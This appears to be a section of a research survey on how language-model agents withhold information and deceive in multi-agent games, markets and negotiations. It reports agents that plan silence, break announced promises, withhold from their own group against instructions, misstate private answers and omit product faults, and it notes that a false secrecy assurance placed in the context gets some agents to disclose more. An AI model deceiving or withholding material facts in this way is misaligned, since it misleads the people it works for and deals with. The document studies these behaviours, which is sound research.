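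Researchers could still use this measurement for interviews. After each of the manager's answers, an observer model could estimate the probability that the alarm was on, that it failed by itself and that somebody switched it off. If the last probability jumped from 10% to 70% after a remark that never mentioned the alarm, the manager would have disclosed something that would not show up in a count of stated facts. The observer should sometimes be given a list of possible explanations and sometimes have to come up with them itself, because a reporter who has seen the inspector's letter starts with such a list and one who hasn't does not.

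## Goals, instructions and assurances that change what agents withhold

A player in a word-guessing game has one secret and loses if it comes out, whereas agents that work or trade together over many rounds hold many facts and can share or withhold them in each round. Several experiments from 2026 vary conditions in this setting, such as the agents' goals, a bonus for sharing or a promise of confidentiality, and measure what the agents withhold.

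### Plans to keep quiet

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, had copies of GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulated world with a settlement that could run low on supplies. The agents could write to one another freely, and their prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Their goals were aligned in one version, competing in another and a mix of the two in a third.

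The aligned agents deceived in 28.7% of their messages, compared with 21.7% for the competitive agents and 19.3% for the mixed groups. But the competitive agents had withdrawn from the conversation and were hoarding resources. They had also planned to deceive in about 80% of the rounds in which they deceived, compared with 19% for the aligned agents. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with a plan, the agent sent no deceptive message because its plan was to withhold something.

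A scorer who checks each message for falsehoods can't detect withholding. Suppose two agents each find a store of grain every round for ten rounds. The first reports every find but lies about the location of three. The second sends only two messages, both true and both about the weather. The first scores 30% for deception and the second scores 0%, even though the second told its partners about none of its stores.

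Counting opportunities to lie instead of messages makes a quiet agent look even better. When Shi and colleagues did this, the gap between aligned and competitive agents grew from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations, because a quiet agent also passes up chances to lie. Checking the quiet agent's answers against a list of information items would show what it withheld.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much deception someone reading only the messages would miss. If 80% of the competitive agents' deceptive rounds were planned, and 61% to 93% of those contained no deceptive message, the reader would miss about half to three quarters of all their deceptive rounds. The same calculation gives 12% to 18% for the aligned agents.

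These results come from one model, and the evidence for planning is what the agents wrote in private. An agent's written plan may have little to do with why it acts, and a quiet agent without one may simply have nothing to report. The competitive agents were also hoarding resources, which isn't the same as withholding information. Goals were not the only influence, since fabrication rose two- to sevenfold between early and late rounds as the settlement ran down. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that includes the experiment, concludes that deception followed scarcity more closely than the agents' goals.

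In a companion experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents could not stay silent. Groups of five played ten rounds of games such as the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15% in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. Where agents broke the most announcements, they had already written more than 90% of the breaks into their private plans.

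The agents that had to announce something planned false promises, while the agents that could stay silent mostly planned to do so. The two experiments used different models and games, so the option of silence may not explain the whole difference. Making the announcement optional in the Diner's Dilemma would test this more cleanly. Broken promises aren't always harmful. In that game, Llama-4-Maverick broke 98% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left all five of its diners better off than the five GPT-5.2 diners.

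An agent's silence is harder to interpret when it has left no written plan. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models exchange messages while fighting a war on a map that each can only partly see. Players announced 22% of their attacks, covered 33% with a placid message about something else and launched 9% without any message. They also talked about the economy while building a missile silo, and left the silo unmentioned more than they did comparable actions. *Age of LLM* warns that this may be forgetfulness rather than concealment. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* adds that training a model to sound plausible, helpful and safe can reward vagueness, so an evasive message needn't reflect any intent to deceive.

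### Withholding with nothing to gain

Agents can also withhold information when doing so benefits nobody. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. The best policy was to ask for the pieces one needed, send the pieces others asked for and submit finished tasks. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

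A model could complete fewer than the program's 204 tasks because it didn't send information or because it didn't ask for it properly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives the share of the 204 tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
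| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared what it had but was bad at asking for information. The three OpenAI models did well when software sent the information for them and badly when they had to send it themselves, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding it. The agents' private reasoning, which included explicit decisions not to help, supports this.

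The result for o3-mini suggests a second cause. With no automation, its agents sent almost as many truthful pieces as others had requested (95%) and completed half the tasks. When software made the requests, they completed only 17%. At the start of a run, each agent is missing about seven of the eight pieces it needs, so automation puts about seven requests in every agent's inbox each round, and more later as copies spread. Some agents may have been slow to answer so many requests, and the task count does not distinguish delay from refusal.

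General ability didn't predict how well a model did. The instruction to cooperate hadn't greatly improved the models that withheld information, but a bonus of about 10% for each truthful piece of information sent did. Spelling out the best policy step by step roughly doubled the output of the models that had trouble with the task itself. Hiding the other agents' progress helped some models and hurt others. It may have helped by giving models less reason to treat the task as a contest.

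These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better. Still, the experiment weakens an assumption behind unraveling. A buyer infers bad news from a seller's silence because she knows that he wants a high price. Some of these agents withheld facts that couldn't hurt them, which disadvantaged their own group, so a listener who inferred a motive from their silence would have been wrong.

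### Comments in a market

The agents in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* had a reason to withhold information. Three agents took turns trading a contract that paid 1 if a company met a profit target and 0 if it didn't. The answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, together determined the outcome. Each agent privately held one or two of these answers. An agent that revealed an answer early let the others trade on it before its next turn. In half of the 3,500 markets, agents could post a public comment with each trade.

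Eight models took part, from the small gemma3:4b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each comment revealed the trader's private answer, withheld it or stated the opposite. Half of the prompts told traders to maximise their payoff over all their turns, and the others told them to consider only the current turn. A trader who planned ahead should withhold more under the longer-term prompt, but the choice of prompt changed the odds of withholding or lying by less than 1%.

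The round mattered more. The next table gives the odds, relative to round 1, that a comment withheld or misstated the trader's answer.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Candour peaked in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Markets lasted 3, 6 or 9 rounds, but the peaks don't seem to come only from traders opening up once they have nothing left to protect. Traders were also more candid in round 6 of the nine-round markets, when everyone still had a turn to come. And the two traders whose last turn came one or two rounds before the end were little or no more candid on that turn.

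The traders seem to have reacted to the numbers 3, 6 and 9 in their prompt without working out when they themselves would stop trading. The third trader always moved in those rounds, so the pattern might instead be an effect of moving third. Either way, the agents weren't timing their disclosures to suit their own interests.

Telling traders the results of earlier markets multiplied the odds of withholding or lying by about 2.4, a larger effect than telling them to be strategic. One of those results was that public comments made no difference to the market's accuracy, and a trader who believes this has less reason to write an informative comment. These markets ran after the others, so timing could explain the difference, but this is unlikely because the model versions were the same. The odds of withholding or lying were also 2.5 to 4 times as high in markets where the outcome was harder to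 work out, possibly because confused traders write vaguer comments.

The experiment also measures "information hoarding" by comparing the length of each trader's public comment with that of a private note. The private notes averaged 84 words and the public comments 40. This seems a poor measure, because the private note had to justify the trade and could be much longer even when a short public comment had revealed the trader's answer.

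### A promise of secrecy

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, changed what the prompt told an agent would happen to its words. The agent represented an inventor who wanted to sell an invention, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details. A buyer who has heard the details no longer needs to pay for them. One proposed solution is to let the two agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders can't read. The software releases the details and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. An inventor who trusts this arrangement should let the agent disclose freely.

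The experiment had four versions, all with the same message from the buyer. In one, the prompt warned the agent that there was no sealed environment and that others might keep, see or leak the messages. In another, the prompt assured the agent that it was working inside a sealed environment. The other two gave the same assurance but also required the agent to run a security check before replying, which passed in one version and failed in the other. Ten models each answered 50 times per version, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it gave away.

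| Model | Warned of leaks | Assured of secrecy | Assured, check passes | Assured, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

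The assurance alone raised the average from 0.30 to 0.45, although the agent could not confirm it. Every version mentioned leaks, so the gain combines the effect of adding the assurance with the effect of removing a warning. An agent given neither would probably score in between.

A failed check lowered disclosure in all ten models, to below the level of agents warned of leaks from the start. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. GPT-4o's disclosure fell from 0.75 to 0.22, and at least half of its replies disclosed nothing. It may have reported the result of the check and left the invention for a later message, but a single reply isn't enough to tell.

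Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. But the agents may simply have been following the prompt, which told them to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks and included a page of background on why disclosure is rational inside a sealed environment. In the versions with a check, it also told them to use the result in their decision. A model that follows those instructions will say less after a failed check. GPT-5.2's figure of 0.44 is more worrying, because it means the agent still gave away nearly half of the invention after the check showed that the environment wasn't secure.

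None of the agents was actually in a sealed environment, and the researchers wrote the results of the checks. Because an agent can judge its situation only from the text in its context, whoever controls that text can get some models to disclose more by giving a false assurance.

An earlier trial with repeated interaction had the opposite result. The researchers had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, with and without a promise that failed negotiations would stay secret. They expected the promise to produce more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages. The researchers suspected that the agents hadn't understood how safe they were, so they went on to test single replies. The promise may also have put players on their guard by mentioning leaks and secrecy.

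### Assurance compared with rapport

In the disclosure models, a plant manager risks less by speaking if a reporter promises not to name him, whether or not he likes her. The inventor's agents can be understood in the same way. The assurance reduced the risk that the prompt described, and the agents gave more weight to the deal. This explanation requires only that a model use the text in its context when deciding what to write, not that it feel safe.

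Rapport develops from how the questioner behaves over several turns, whereas the inventor's agents got their assurance from the system prompt before the buyer wrote anything. Because the buyer's message was always the same, the experiment can't show whether a kinder buyer would have learned more.

Here, a failed check mattered far more than a passed one. A failed check is more informative regardless of what the agent feels, because it contradicts what the prompt has just promised, while a passed one only repeats it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that agents lose trust as people do, though it resembles the counselling sessions that Srivastava and colleagues rated, in which a typical fall in trust was about twice the size of a typical rise.

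A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of rapport from that of assurances. The buyer would be either warm or brusque over several turns, and the prompt would either warn of leaks or promise secrecy. If a warm buyer got more information than a brusque one from agents warned of leaks, the stated risk couldn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation would be that models have learned from human conversation that people open up to kind listeners, and reproduce the pattern when they speak for somebody else. This would matter to an inventor deciding whether to let such an agent negotiate.

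### Agents that sell and negotiate

Many agents have goals that conflict with candour. The 2024 study *AI-LieDar* had agents talk to simulated customers while pursuing goals that telling the truth would hinder, such as selling a car with faults. Every model it tested was truthful less than half the time. Later experiments, such as MixTalk with its used-car dealers, have looked more closely at what sellers leave out.

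A negotiator is sometimes right to withhold information. A buyer's agent may know that its client hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would ask for $1,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of what happens when the other side does learn such figures. The experimenters decided what each agent's prompt revealed about the other side, though agents that negotiated in conversation could also choose to reveal more.

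In one setting, two agents exchanged goods, and in the other, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price in an auction. Each setting had a coarse and a full version. The coarse version told agents only how the others ranked the goods, or how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost. The full version gave every exact figure. Agents had to maximise their own gains, and the table shows the share of the greatest possible total gain they achieved together.

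| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Exact figures can prevent a sale when both sides know them. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. If each knows only its own figure, the buyer might bid 55 and the seller might ask for 45, and they trade at 50. If each also knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid 42 and the seller may ask for 58, and they don't trade. In one-to-one bargaining, Grok 4.7 proposed more balanced offers when it had exact figures but reached much less balanced outcomes, because the figures helped it both to find a fair deal and to hold out for an unfair one.

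Omission needs a different standard in a negotiation than in an interview about an accident. A buyer's agent that withholds its client's $1,000 limit is serving that client, and Erdogan and colleagues find that full disclosure can leave both sides worse off. A seller's agent that doesn't mention a cracked engine gains from the buyer's mistake. A benchmark that counts every withheld fact as deception would treat both agents as deceptive. *AgentDecept* distinguishes them better by testing whether the omission leaves the other party with a false understanding of something material, since a buyer's agent that declines to name its limit doesn't mislead anyone about the goods.

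Besides having an agent disclose or conceal information, designers can give the exact figures to a mediator that proposes an agreement without passing either side's figures to the other. This arrangement works like a disclosure gate.

### Agents in use

Agents already negotiate with real money. In December 2025, about 70 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in an experiment called Project Deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants exchanged the goods. Walmart has used automated negotiation with its suppliers. Robinhood, a US trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

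However, there seems to be no documented case of a deployed sales or customer-service agent omitting a material fact because doing so served its goal. Every rate of withholding in this section comes from an experiment. Omissions by deployed agents are hard to notice, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they are rare. A customer who never hears about a fault has no reason to complain until the product breaks, and may then blame the manufacturer. Proving the omission would require the agent's logs, to show whether the fault was in its context when the customer asked. The company that deployed the agent usually holds those logs.

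Even with the logs, an investigator would have to show that the agent's goal influenced the omission. She could replay the customer's questions to two copies of the agent, giving only one a sales target in its prompt. If the copy with the target mentioned the cracked engine in 40 of 100 replays and the other mentioned it in 90, the target would be the likely cause of the difference.
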